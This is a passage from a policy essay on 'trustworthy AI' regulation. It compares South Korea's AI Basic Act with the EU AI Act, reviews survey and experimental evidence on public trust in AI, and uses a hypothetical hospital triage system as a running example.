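Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because they used different measures of fairness and the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

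In an emergency department, equal false positive rates are probably the right thing to give up. A defendant wrongly rated as high risk may stay in jail, whereas a patient wrongly rated as urgent is seen sooner and makes other patients wait longer. This argument depends on knowing how emergency departments work, and nobody could derive it from the word "trustworthy" or the word "fair".

### The lawyers' reply

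Lawyers tend to find the complaint about vagueness a little naive, because law is full of vague words. Drivers must take reasonable care, and employers must provide safe workplaces. Legal theorists distinguish "rules", such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from "standards", such as a duty to drive carefully. (These have nothing to do with technical standards, so "open terms" is a less confusing name for them.)

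In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from open terms by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide much of what an open term requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, and open terms take more work each time someone applies them. Kaplow concluded that rules make more sense for situations that come up often. Triage software makes the same kind of decision thousands of times a week, which is an argument for a rule about its error rates, though perhaps not for one about every unusual way it could fail.

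The word "reasonable" shows how courts can give an open term a more definite meaning. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man had stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it could catch fire, but he said he would "chance it". The hay caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own judgement, but the court asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. Later courts adapted that question to particular professions. Under a 1957 English ruling, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Since a 1997 ruling, that opinion must also stand up to logical analysis.

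"Reasonable" also comes with a way to make trade-offs. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote it as an inequality: people must take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Judges seldom do the arithmetic, but they know to weigh the burden of the precaution against the probability and size of the harm.

An open term therefore seems to need at least a question that a judge or inspector can ask about the case at hand, someone with the authority to answer it publicly, and enough cases for people to learn from the answers. "Trustworthy" can meet these conditions. American federal courts admit business records as evidence unless the circumstances indicate "a lack of trustworthiness". Judges consider, among other things, who made the record, how they made it, and whether they had a motive to distort it. A judge could apply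 this test to a hospital's triage log in a negligence trial.

The problem is less the word itself than how much AI policy uses it to cover. The evidence rule uses "trustworthiness" for one property of one kind of object, for the benefit of one decision-maker. An inspector assessing whether triage software is trustworthy would have to consider at least half a dozen properties and several groups of people, with no equivalent of Hand's inequality for weighing them.

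Courts will also have few cases in which to define "trustworthy" where it appears only in a law's statement of purpose, as in Article 1 of the EU's AI Act. Technical standards could define it faster than courts could, provided the law makes clear what the standards should achieve.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law in force since 22 January 2026, has the phrase "Foundation for Trust" in its full title. In the translation published by the American research centre CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), Article 1 gives the Act's purpose as protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness, with building trust as a means to these ends.

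The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English table of contents (2026) titles Chapter IV "Ensuring AI Ethics and Trustworthiness". The last word translates the Korean *sinroeseong*, which can mean either trustworthiness or reliability. Philosophers have written whole papers on the difference, and translators disagree on which word to use. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, translates the aim of Article 34 as "safety and trustworthiness", while the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* uses "safety and reliability".

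Chapter IV has ten articles. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and are used in listed areas such as health care, hiring and transport.

| Article | Content | Binding on companies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | The government may publish AI ethics principles | No |
| 28 | Companies, universities and research institutes may set up their own ethics committees | No |
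| 29 | The government prepares policies to build trust in AI | No |
| 30 | The government supports verification and certification, with financial help for smaller firms | No |
| 31 | Tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and label what generative AI produces | Yes |
| 32 | Manage the risks of systems trained with very large amounts of computation, and report to the ministry | Yes |
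| 33 | Check before release whether a system is high-impact | Yes |
| 34 | For high-impact AI: risk management, explanations, user protection, human oversight and records | Yes |
| 35 | Assess the effects of high-impact AI on people's fundamental rights | Only to "endeavor" to do so |
| 36 | Foreign companies above certain thresholds must appoint a representative in South Korea | Yes |

Half of the chapter is therefore encouragement. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, describes Articles 27 to 30 as soft law and says that the certification supported under Article 30 is voluntary. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards body, already runs a private scheme of this type, which awards an "AI trustworthiness" certificate. Yun (2026) reports that the telecoms company KT obtained one for its language model in July.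 Article 35 creates an incentive for impact assessments by requiring public bodies to give priority consideration to products that have undergone one.

Article 34 requires companies to take the measures it lists "to ensure the safety and trustworthiness of AI", but no binding article simply requires them to be trustworthy. For most of the listed measures, the word only states their purpose. In the last item, it also limits what a presidential committee can require, because the committee may add further measures for the same purpose. How much it can add depends on how broadly one reads "trustworthiness". Under the EU group's list, the added measures could even cover a system's effects on the environment.

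The fines are small, at up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ministry of science can impose them on only three grounds: ignoring an order to correct or stop a violation, failing to give the required notice that a product uses AI, and failing to appoint a representative. A provider of high-impact software with no risk management plan would therefore face a fine only if the ministry investigated, ordered the provider to make a plan, and found that it still had not. Skipping the Article 33 check is not a ground for a fine, and the forum does not list it among the violations that can trigger an investigation.

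The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year. Until it ends, officials will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Companies must still meet their duties during this period, because the government has deferred only the sanctions, as the lawyer 이 (2026) notes in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. The grace period gives firms time to adapt, but it also means few investigations and published decisions, and an open term needs these to acquire a clear meaning.

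### Would the triage software be high-impact?

The triage software is used in health care, which is on the Act's list of areas, but the ministry's guideline adds a second test, which 이 describes as one of seriousness. Its factors include how far the risk extends, how often it arises, what happens if the system malfunctions and how much people actually intervene.

Park reports that the final guideline covers health services only where medical staff cannot actively intervene, and medical devices only in the highest risk class. It probably wouldn't cover the triage software, because the nurse can overrule it. The ministry has said that few systems other than highly automated cars currently qualify.

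이 warns companies not to rely too heavily on the claim that a person makes the final decision. If staff simply copy the AI's ranking, a human name on the form will do little to show that the system's effect is minor. The same triage software might then be high-impact in a hospital where nurses never change its results, but not in one where they often do. The provider has to decide whether the software is high-impact before release, when it may not know which kind of hospital will buy it.

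Even if the software did qualify, the Act would mainly protect the hospital. Article 34 requires a plan to protect "users", defined as those who receive AI products or services, and the ministry's guidelines count organisations that deploy AI among them. Patients are "affected persons", whom Park finds protected only by the impact assessment in Article 35, the one that companies need only endeavour to carry out. (The guidelines recommend considering affected people in user protection plans too, which Park thinks adds to the confusion.)

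Park traces this to the ministry's attempt to spare businesses that merely use AI. The Act puts its duties on "AI business operators" without clearly distinguishing between those who develop a system, those who resell it and those who use it on other people. Instead of asking parliament to amend the Act, the ministry interpreted it as exempting businesses that use AI on other people from the duties and including them among those it protects. Park helped draft the reform proposals that the presidential AI council later took up, and so is not a neutral observer. But the point about patients follows from the definitions, and the council has asked the ministry to amend the law so that it protects affected persons.

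### The first year

Companies' questions suggest where the Act is unclear. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online consultations by September 2026. Of these, 212 were about transparency duties and 117 about whether a system was high-impact, together 71 per cent of the total.

The transparency duty is among the most concrete in the Act, so vague words like "trustworthy" cannot explain all of the difficulty. Many more companies use generative AI than sell high-impact systems, so this duty would raise more questions even if the text were perfect. But the duty also has real problems. The ministry's guideline lets companies mark AI-generated content visibly or invisibly. If they use an invisible mark, such as machine-readable data in the file, they must also tell people at least once, in words or sound, that the content is AI-generated.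 Critics say this leaves little reason to choose an invisible mark. Park adds that two paragraphs of Article 31 largely duplicate each other because of a drafting error. A bill in committee would divide the labelling duties between the developers of AI models and the companies that build services on them.

The questions about high-impact AI are closer to the objection about vagueness. 조 quotes a law professor at Hanyang University who says people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant impact" and wants the criteria in binding legislation rather than ministry notices. This is Kaplow's argument for rules. Companies have to classify their systems before release, so criteria settled afterwards come too late to help them.

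Complaints continued in November, when a lawyer said it was still unclear who bears which duties. The lawyer also said there were too few procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system's own action causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). That month, the vice-chair of the presidential council promised to set a common direction for ministries drafting their own AI laws, so that companies could predict what rules were coming (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*).

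In August the government had also published national ethics principles of the kind Article 27 provides for. They set out three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. In Lee (2026), *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University calls them a declaration of values, with no sanctions for ignoring them. That is true, but Article 27 provides only for non-binding principles.

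An unnamed industry official quoted by Lee says the principles are things AI companies obviously have to do anyway, which is a more damaging criticism, though perhaps an unintended one. A company can easily believe this of "fairness" if nobody asks whether it has equalised precision or false positive rates. The government plans to follow up with sector-specific examples and checklists, which could address such questions.

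ITIF thinks Articles 33 to 35 test whether companies have completed the paperwork, not whether their systems work. Article 34's list of measures, for example, sets no maximum miss rate for triage software. ITIF wants each ministry to supply the missing detail by setting measurable outcomes for its own sector.

Park would rely more on international technical standards. The ministry already does this to some extent, as its guideline on Article 34 draws on NIST's framework, the EU's AI Act and TTA's guide to developing trustworthy AI. TTA also adopted a Korean industry standard for AI trustworthiness in December 2023, as the law firm Shin & Kim's *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* (2023) records. But Park insists that a statute itself must specify some things unambiguously, above all who has to protect whom.

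This division of work is useful. Lawmakers could leave the acceptable miss rate for triage software to a body of emergency doctors and statisticians, who know more about it and can revise it more easily. But lawmakers should decide for themselves whether the provider owes patients anything. The choice between equal precision and equal false positive rates is harder to assign, because it looks technical but is partly a decision about which patients should bear the software's mistakes.

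## Does regulating for trustworthiness lead people to trust AI, and should it?

The policy case for trustworthy AI depends on the prediction that people will trust systems that deserve it and then use them more. In a 2020 white paper that preceded the AI Act, the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor" holding back the uptake of AI. Researchers have some evidence on both parts of the prediction.

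### Acceptable to whom?

The most detailed criticism comes from Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. They examined the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Commission treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "acceptably risky". The proposal banned uses with unacceptable risks and allowed high-risk systems onto the market only if, among other things, their residual risks were acceptable.
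2. Experts decide what is acceptable, and these experts usually work for the provider.
3. The public's trust depends on much else, such as which institution is using the AI, what for, and whether a person is involved.
4. A system can therefore pass its assessment without winning anyone's trust, and people can trust a system that ought to fail.

Studies of other technologies have found that people who trust the institutions in charge of a technology also tend to find its risks acceptable, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust leads to acceptance, the AI Act can succeed only if people already trust the Act and those who enforce it. If acceptance leads to trust, then trust will depend on how AI turns out and how people feel about it generally. In either case, trust will depend little on an engineer's judgement that a residual risk is acceptable.

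The first step is a little unfair to the Commission, since any safety law has to draw a line somewhere, and drawing one is not a claim about how people feel. The argument is much stronger against the prediction about uptake. Laux and colleagues also object that trustworthiness is not settled when a product goes on sale, because providers and public bodies have to keep demonstrating it. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale.

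For the third step, Laux and colleagues searched two research databases in April 2022 for work on trust in public-sector AI. They found 541 papers and narrowed these to 71, of which 13 normative and nine empirical papers met all their criteria. The empirical studies are few, and they measured trust in such different ways that their results are hard to combine. Laux and colleagues note that none had participants from the EU, although one was a British study from 2016, when Britain was still a member.

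The findings also vary. In one American study, people gave more weight to forecasts from algorithms than to those from human experts. In another, people were less willing to take a case to an algorithmic judge than to a human one, and trusted the algorithmic judge less. Japanese participants trusted chatbots less for questions about parenting than for those about sorting waste.

Studies more consistently find that people like to know a human is involved. In a Japanese experiment on nursing care plans, more participants trusted a plan prepared with AI if they learned that a human remained part of the decision. Laux and colleagues point out that this makes trust easy to manipulate. A hospital could tell patients that a nurse reviews every triage decision, and they might feel reassured even if the nurses never changed one.

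### What surveys show

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Fifty-four per cent were wary of trusting AI, although 72 per cent accepted its use. Seventy per cent thought regulation necessary, and only 43 per cent thought current laws adequate.

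The evidence on whether trust leads to use is mixed. Employees who trusted AI more at work also used it more often, with a correlation of 0.46. But in the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent while trust in AI fell in most of them. They note that the two surveys questioned different people, so the results show national trends, not changes in individuals' views. Among employees who never used AI at work, 58 per cent said that it was not helpful or necessary for their job, and only 12 per cent said that they did not trust it. Lack of trust probably holds back some use, but it does not seem to be the main obstacle here.

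The step from regulation to trust is less well supported than it first appears. In the team's statistical model, "institutional" factors predicted trust most strongly, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for the benefits people expected from AI. But these factors combine a belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence that companies, governments and others will use it in the public interest. Both are opinions, and most respondents did not know of any law or policy that applied to AI. A general good feeling about AI may lead someone to say that the laws are adequate, the companies are decent and the systems deserve trust.

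Differences between income groups strengthen this suspicion. Sixty-nine per cent of high earners thought existing regulation sufficient, compared with 28 per cent of low earners. Differences between countries may explain some of that gap, but high earners are not generally covered by AI laws that much better than those covering low earners.

Other researchers treat trust as a possible cause of support for regulation rather than an effect of regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses data from 1,099 Americans to test whether trust in government, AI companies and AI itself predicts support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Surveys like these, which question each person once, cannot establish whether trust affects support for regulation or the reverse.

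A comparison within the EU is more informative, because the same AI Act applies in every member state. Pew Research Center (2025) found that around seven in ten adults in Germany and the Netherlands trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, but only around four in ten in Greece and Italy did. In nearly all of the 25 countries surveyed, people with a favourable view of the EU were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. These findings concern trust in a regulator rather than in AI, but they suggest that people judge the law partly by their existing opinion of the EU.

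### Do labels change anyone's mind?

Experiments can show cause better than surveys because researchers control what each participant sees. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to a financial adviser. They randomly assigned each person one of four advisers: a robot with no quality label, a robot certified by TÜV (a body that Germans know from car inspections), a robot with formal verification, or a certified human. The formal verification was a mathematical proof that the robot would follow the client's preferences.

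| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot, no label | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robot, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences between the three robots were not statistically significant for trust or for money. The verified robot's higher median is suggestive, but chance could easily explain it. The one clear effect of verification was that people who saw that label felt they understood the robot better than people who saw no label did.

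The researchers then told half of the participants that their investment had gained 10 per cent a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. Participants rated the successful advisers 4.91 out of 7 for dependability and the unsuccessful ones 3.42, even though the text attributed the results partly to the market. The results thus affected trust much more than the mathematical proof, which participants largely ignored.

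There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Participants did not risk their own money, and the researchers did not explain formal verification at length. The labels also came with warnings, including one that certification did not ensure that the robot functioned correctly. These warnings may have reduced the labels' reassuring effect.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) contrasts two other experiments, one in which labels increased trust in AI and one in which they did not. One possible explanation is that labels increase trust most when people are undecided about a system. Information about ethics may affect trust even less than labels do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2023 Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust in government AI projects. Their earlier attitudes to privacy, government and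 AI predicted that trust better.

These results don't match how people expect to react. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, four in five respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI if assurance measures such as monitoring, human oversight or independent checks were in place. In a British survey reported by the technology news site DIGIT, 72 per cent said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2022/23. People may be sincere in these answers but still not react much when they see a certificate.

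### Why more trust is the wrong target

Suppose that regulation did raise trust. Whether this was good would depend on the system.

| | The triage software deserves trust | It does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Nurses trust it** | Trust is well placed, and patients benefit | Nurses stop checking, and critically ill patients wait |
| **Nurses do not trust it** | Nurses ignore good advice, and the hospital wastes its money | Distrust is well placed, and nurses catch the mistakes |

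Onora O'Neill has long argued that the sensible aim is well-placed trust, with more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy. A campaign that simply raised trust would make nurses more likely to trust both good and bad software. Suppose 80 hospitals have good software and 20 have bad, and nurses trust the software in half of each group. If the campaign raises that to 90 per cent, the number of hospitals where nurses correctly trust or distrust their software increases from 50 to 74, but the number where they trust bad software also increases, from 10 to 18. Since missed heart attacks are much worse than ignored good advice, the campaign could easily do more harm than good.

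Trust can also be well placed by accident. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, whose idea of a "contract" between people and AI was discussed earlier, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether people would trust the system less if it became worse at keeping its contract. If a nurse trusts good triage software because its screen looks professional, that trust fails the test, because the nurse would keep trusting the software after an update that made its triage worse.

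The people in the bottom left of the table may also be reasonable. A patient from a group that hospitals have treated badly may have good reason to doubt a certificate that reassures other people, even if the software is excellent. Laux and colleagues mention this possibility. Because of it, a government cannot assume that distrust of a certified system is a misunderstanding that better publicity would clear up.

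Over-reliance is a behaviour and does not always require trust. Two-thirds of employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had at some point relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56 per cent said that AI had led them to make mistakes. Some may have trusted the output too much, but others may have been in a hurry. A tired triage nurse with thirty people in the waiting room could accept the software's ranking without trusting it. Lowering the nurse's trust would not help in that case, but adding another nurse to the shift might.

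Labels can add to the problem when people take them to cover more than they certify. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that covered online shops' business and security practices. The seal led consumers to expect better products, although it did not cover product quality.

### What the aim can do without producing trust

Defenders of the aim can accept most of this, because a purpose clause has other uses, such as guiding interpretation. Suppose a triage nurse has a button to override the software but only five seconds for each patient. If it is unclear whether this counts as human oversight, a court can consider the law's purpose and conclude that a button the nurse has no time to press does little to make the system deserve trust. But the provider's lawyers could also cite Article 1, since it aims to promote uptake too, and hospitals may not want to buy software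 that takes more of a nurse's time.

The phrase "trustworthy AI" also helps laws pass, because companies that want more customers and campaigners who want more protection can both support it. Jascha Bareis, in *The trustification of AI* (2024), counts narratives and rhetoric among the dimensions of trustworthy AI because they mediate conflicts over how to govern it. The phrase causes problems later, though, when a standards committee has to settle what the negotiators left open.

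A stronger defence is that the experiments test the wrong thing. Most people trust aeroplanes because they hardly ever crash, partly thanks to decades of enforced rules, and not because they have read a certificate. If the AI Act reduced failures, trust could follow slowly, and an online experiment with a label would not detect it. The German participants' strong reaction to success and failure fits this account quite well, but nobody can test it on the AI Act yet, because the main duties for high-risk systems have not begun to apply.

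*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* makes a related argument about the final Act. Patients cannot inspect triage software, so the Act gives them a shortcut, the CE marking, which indicates that a high-risk system complies with the law. Public authorities oversee the certification behind the mark. The shortcut leads to well-placed trust only if the mark is hard to get for untrustworthy software.

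### Regulation as organised distrust

On a different view, regulation exists because people should not have to trust providers. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies institutionalise distrust through elections, courts and limits on power, and that citizens trust democratic government more as a result. Event logs, inspections and fines apply the same idea to AI. The logs are needed because people can't simply take the triage provider's word for how well its software works. The public seems to want this kind of protection. In the survey reported by DIGIT, 88 per cent thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

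Sztompka added that the checks should be widely available but rarely needed, because constant use suggests that something is badly wrong. Openness can also reduce trust. Britain once required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, partly to show that scientists were trustworthy. According to O'Neill, cited by Laux and colleagues, the reports seem only to have increased public mistrust. Lawmakers who judged the policy by levels of trust would have had a reason to stop publishing the reports, even though the public had learned something true from them.

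Even with checks, patients still have to trust the people who do the checking. Laux and colleagues therefore recommend impartial intermediaries that can examine AI systems on the public's behalf and explain the results in terms ordinary people can use. They doubt that the proposal's notified bodies would be independent enough, because providers could choose which body to hire and would pay its fees. A body that wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. Triage software that is not a medical device would not face even this outside scrutiny before sale.

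## How do the EU AI Act and European aviation rules turn trustworthiness into duties?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a triage system does most of the checking itself before sale, so how strict the law is depends largely on what the provider has to check. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as it has stood since July 2026.

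### Why the triage system is high-risk

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under one of the product laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. Triage software can meet both conditions.

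A system is exempt from the Annex III route if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The triage provider might claim this exemption because the nurse makes the final decision. The claim would probably fail, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and EU data protection law counts predicting someone's health from personal data as profiling. A provider that claims the exemption must record its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show authorities the reasoning on request. The EU is stricter here than South Korea, where the nurse's power to overrule the software probably keeps it out of the high-impact category.

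### What Articles 9 to 15 require

| Article | Duty | For the triage system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, reduce them, test the system, and repeat this throughout its life | Find out what the software does when a hurried nurse leaves a field blank |
| 10, data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias | Include enough patients of every age that the hospital treats |
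| 11, documentation | Write a technical file before sale that demonstrates compliance | Explain how the team chose and tested the model |
| 12, logging | Build the system so that it records relevant events automatically | Record each ranking and each change by a nurse |
| 13, transparency | Give the hospital clear instructions, including accuracy, limits and known risks | State the miss rate, and warn about carbon monoxide poisoning |
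| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system, and help them to notice when they rely on it too much | Provide an override button and show which measurements drove the ranking |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep it up throughout the system's life | Keep missing few critically ill patients, even with faulty sensors |

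The table contains no numbers because the articles contain none. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the provider to work out what that is. But Article 9 usefully requires the provider to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, so the provider cannot set the target after seeing the result.

The result still depends heavily on the choice of threshold. In the invented test described earlier, the software put 12 of 400 critically ill patients in the low queue, a miss rate of 3 per cent. With that sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from a little under 2 to a little over 5 per cent. The software would pass if the provider's threshold was "no more than 3 per cent of the test patients", but fail if the provider wanted 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 4 per cent. Article 9 requires only that the threshold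 suit the system's intended purpose.

Article 13 gives the hospital some protection against a lax choice, because the instructions must state the accuracy the hospital can expect and the metrics used to measure it. "When appropriate", they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups. A hospital could then use the instructions to compare two competing products, provided that both companies had measured the same thing.

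EU law treats data on ethnicity as especially sensitive, but a new Article 4a lets the provider process such data if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The July 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers, meaning those who use a system in their work, such as hospitals. Fairness and privacy are both on the trustworthiness lists, and the conflict between them is one of the few such conflicts for which the Act gives a fairly detailed procedure.

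Deployers also have duties. Under Article 26, a hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor the software, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly helps the nurse who has five seconds for each patient. But the same article leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures. An inspector could argue that one nurse for thirty patients is not "necessary support", and the hospital could reply that the article lets it decide its own staffing.

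Article 17 adds duties about the company itself. The provider must have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring, incident reports and software changes, with named people responsible for each. A small company's procedures can be lighter if they still ensure compliance.

### How much risk may remain?

No triage software catches every urgent case, so the Act has to allow some residual risk. Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, as well as the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges. For software that is not a medical device, the provider will judge first. Smuha, among others, criticised this arrangement when the Commission first proposed the Act.

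A second, stricter instruction requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The wording in the Commission's 2021 proposal was "as far as possible", which the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued in 2023 was unworkable, particularly if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and the weighing of costs against benefits.

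Suppose the triage provider could lower the software's cut-off so that it missed 4 of the 400 patients instead of 12, but put 60 per cent of all arrivals in the high-priority queue instead of 30. The longer queue would delay the critically ill patients in it, so the change might not reduce the total risk. A literal reading of the duty would still require the change, because changing one number is technically feasible, and would then require further changes until everybody was in the high-priority queue. Article 9 addresses this kind of problem by requiring providers to consider how their measures interact and to find an appropriate balance. Medical device law similarly defines reducing risk "as far as possible" as reducing it without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

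Cases are harder when a safety measure's only drawback is its cost. Suppose a provider could prevent one missed patient every ten years by spending €5 million on more training data, which is also technically feasible and would harm nobody. Under Learned Hand's inequality, a court would compare the €5 million with the expected harm, and the provider might well win. A test of technical feasibility requires the provider to spend the money or keep the product off the market.

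Article 9 of the final text covers only risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate information, so the provider can argue that spending €5 million for one patient a decade is unreasonable. An inspector can reply that this wording limits which risks the provider must deal with, and that the provider must reduce those risks as far as technology allows. No court has settled the point, because the duties do not yet apply.

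The reasonable reading seems better, since the alternative could deprive hospitals of software safer than what they have now. But the reasonable reading gives the provider more discretion over a judgement in which it has a financial interest. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that such judgements need more legitimacy than a company can give them, and call for detailed guidance or involvement by regulators, with a say for the people affected.

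### Where the word "trustworthy" appears

Articles 8 to 25 contain the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of the companies that supply them. They do not use "trustworthy" or "trustworthiness". The word appears in Article 1, as part of the Act's purpose, and in Article 95, which lists the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI as one of the sources that voluntary codes of conduct may draw on.

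The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but are not binding, refer to trustworthiness more freely. Ferrario notes that two of them connect the mandatory requirements with high levels of trustworthiness, without specifying how high or how to measure it. Another encourages providers to voluntarily adopt further requirements from the expert group's guidelines.

None of the triage provider's duties therefore depends on the word "trustworthiness". An inspector could find that the software's accuracy was not appropriate or that its data was not sufficiently representative, but could not find a separate breach of trustworthiness. Words like "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "acceptable" are vague too, but they are an improvement because each applies to one property at a time. Emergency doctors can sensibly argue about an appropriate miss rate, and a court can settle the argument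 without first deciding how accuracy compares with privacy.

### Who carries out the assessment

Before sale, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. The kind of system determines who carries out the assessment.

| System | Who assesses it | Main duties apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage software that is not a medical device | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
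| Triage software that is a medical device and needs a notified body | The notified body, under medical device law, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment | Apparently 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components of products such as lifts | Whoever the law on that product specifies | 2 August 2028 |
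| AI in aircraft | Aviation authorities, under aviation law | Whenever aviation rules provide |

In the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council did not expressly settle which of the two starting dates in the second row applies to a system that falls under both Annex I and Annex III. On the plain wording, software with a use listed in Annex III has to comply by the earlier date, even if it also falls under Annex I.

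When the provider assesses itself, it checks its quality management system against Article 17, compares the technical file with the requirements and confirms that the design process and the monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the product and registers the system. It must keep the declaration and the technical file for ten years. Authorities can ask for the file at any time, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the system is used on patients.

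A notified body would read it. Because these bodies are in short supply, the amendment temporarily lets those already approved under product laws assess AI, if the authorities checked certain aspects of their competence and independence when approving them. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment also confirms that some manufacturers don't need a notified body. If the law on their product lets them assess it themselves when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so after adding high-risk AI, but only if they also follow harmonised standards (or equivalent specifications from the Commission) for all of the AI Act's requirements.

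### Is it still the same system?

After selling the software, the provider must collect and review evidence of how it performs in hospitals. If a patient dies because the software ranked a heart attack as low priority, the provider must report the death to the authorities as a serious incident within ten days of learning of it. If a hospital has reason to think that the software endangers patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the software and inform the provider and the authorities.

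The Commission was originally going to prescribe a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Providers will be freer to fit the plan to their own organisation, but inspectors may find it harder to compare companies' figures.

Monitoring leads to changes, and Loi asked in 2019 whether software that the provider has retrained is still the system that people had come to trust. Legally, the question is whether the change is a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to a recital, a system modified in this way counts as a new system and needs a new conformity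 assessment.

Ferrario tests the definition on the case of an emergency department with software much like that described here. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older patients hardest, so new patients no longer resemble those in the training data. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight. It also adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and a feature that shows staff what would have changed a patient's ranking. Meanwhile, the hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Clinicians then notice that the explanations have become circular and no longer help them talk to families. The provider insists that the system is the same because its accuracy has hardly changed. Many clinicians think it is a different system and needs a full reassessment.

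A change that leaves accuracy stable may still be a substantial modification under the Act, because the requirements also cover bias, transparency and oversight. The retraining would not count as one if the provider had planned for it, for example by stating in the original file that it would retrain every month and keep the miss rate under 3 per cent. The age constraints and the explanations look more like substantial modifications, because the provider did not foresee them and both could affect whether the software meets the requirements on data and transparency.

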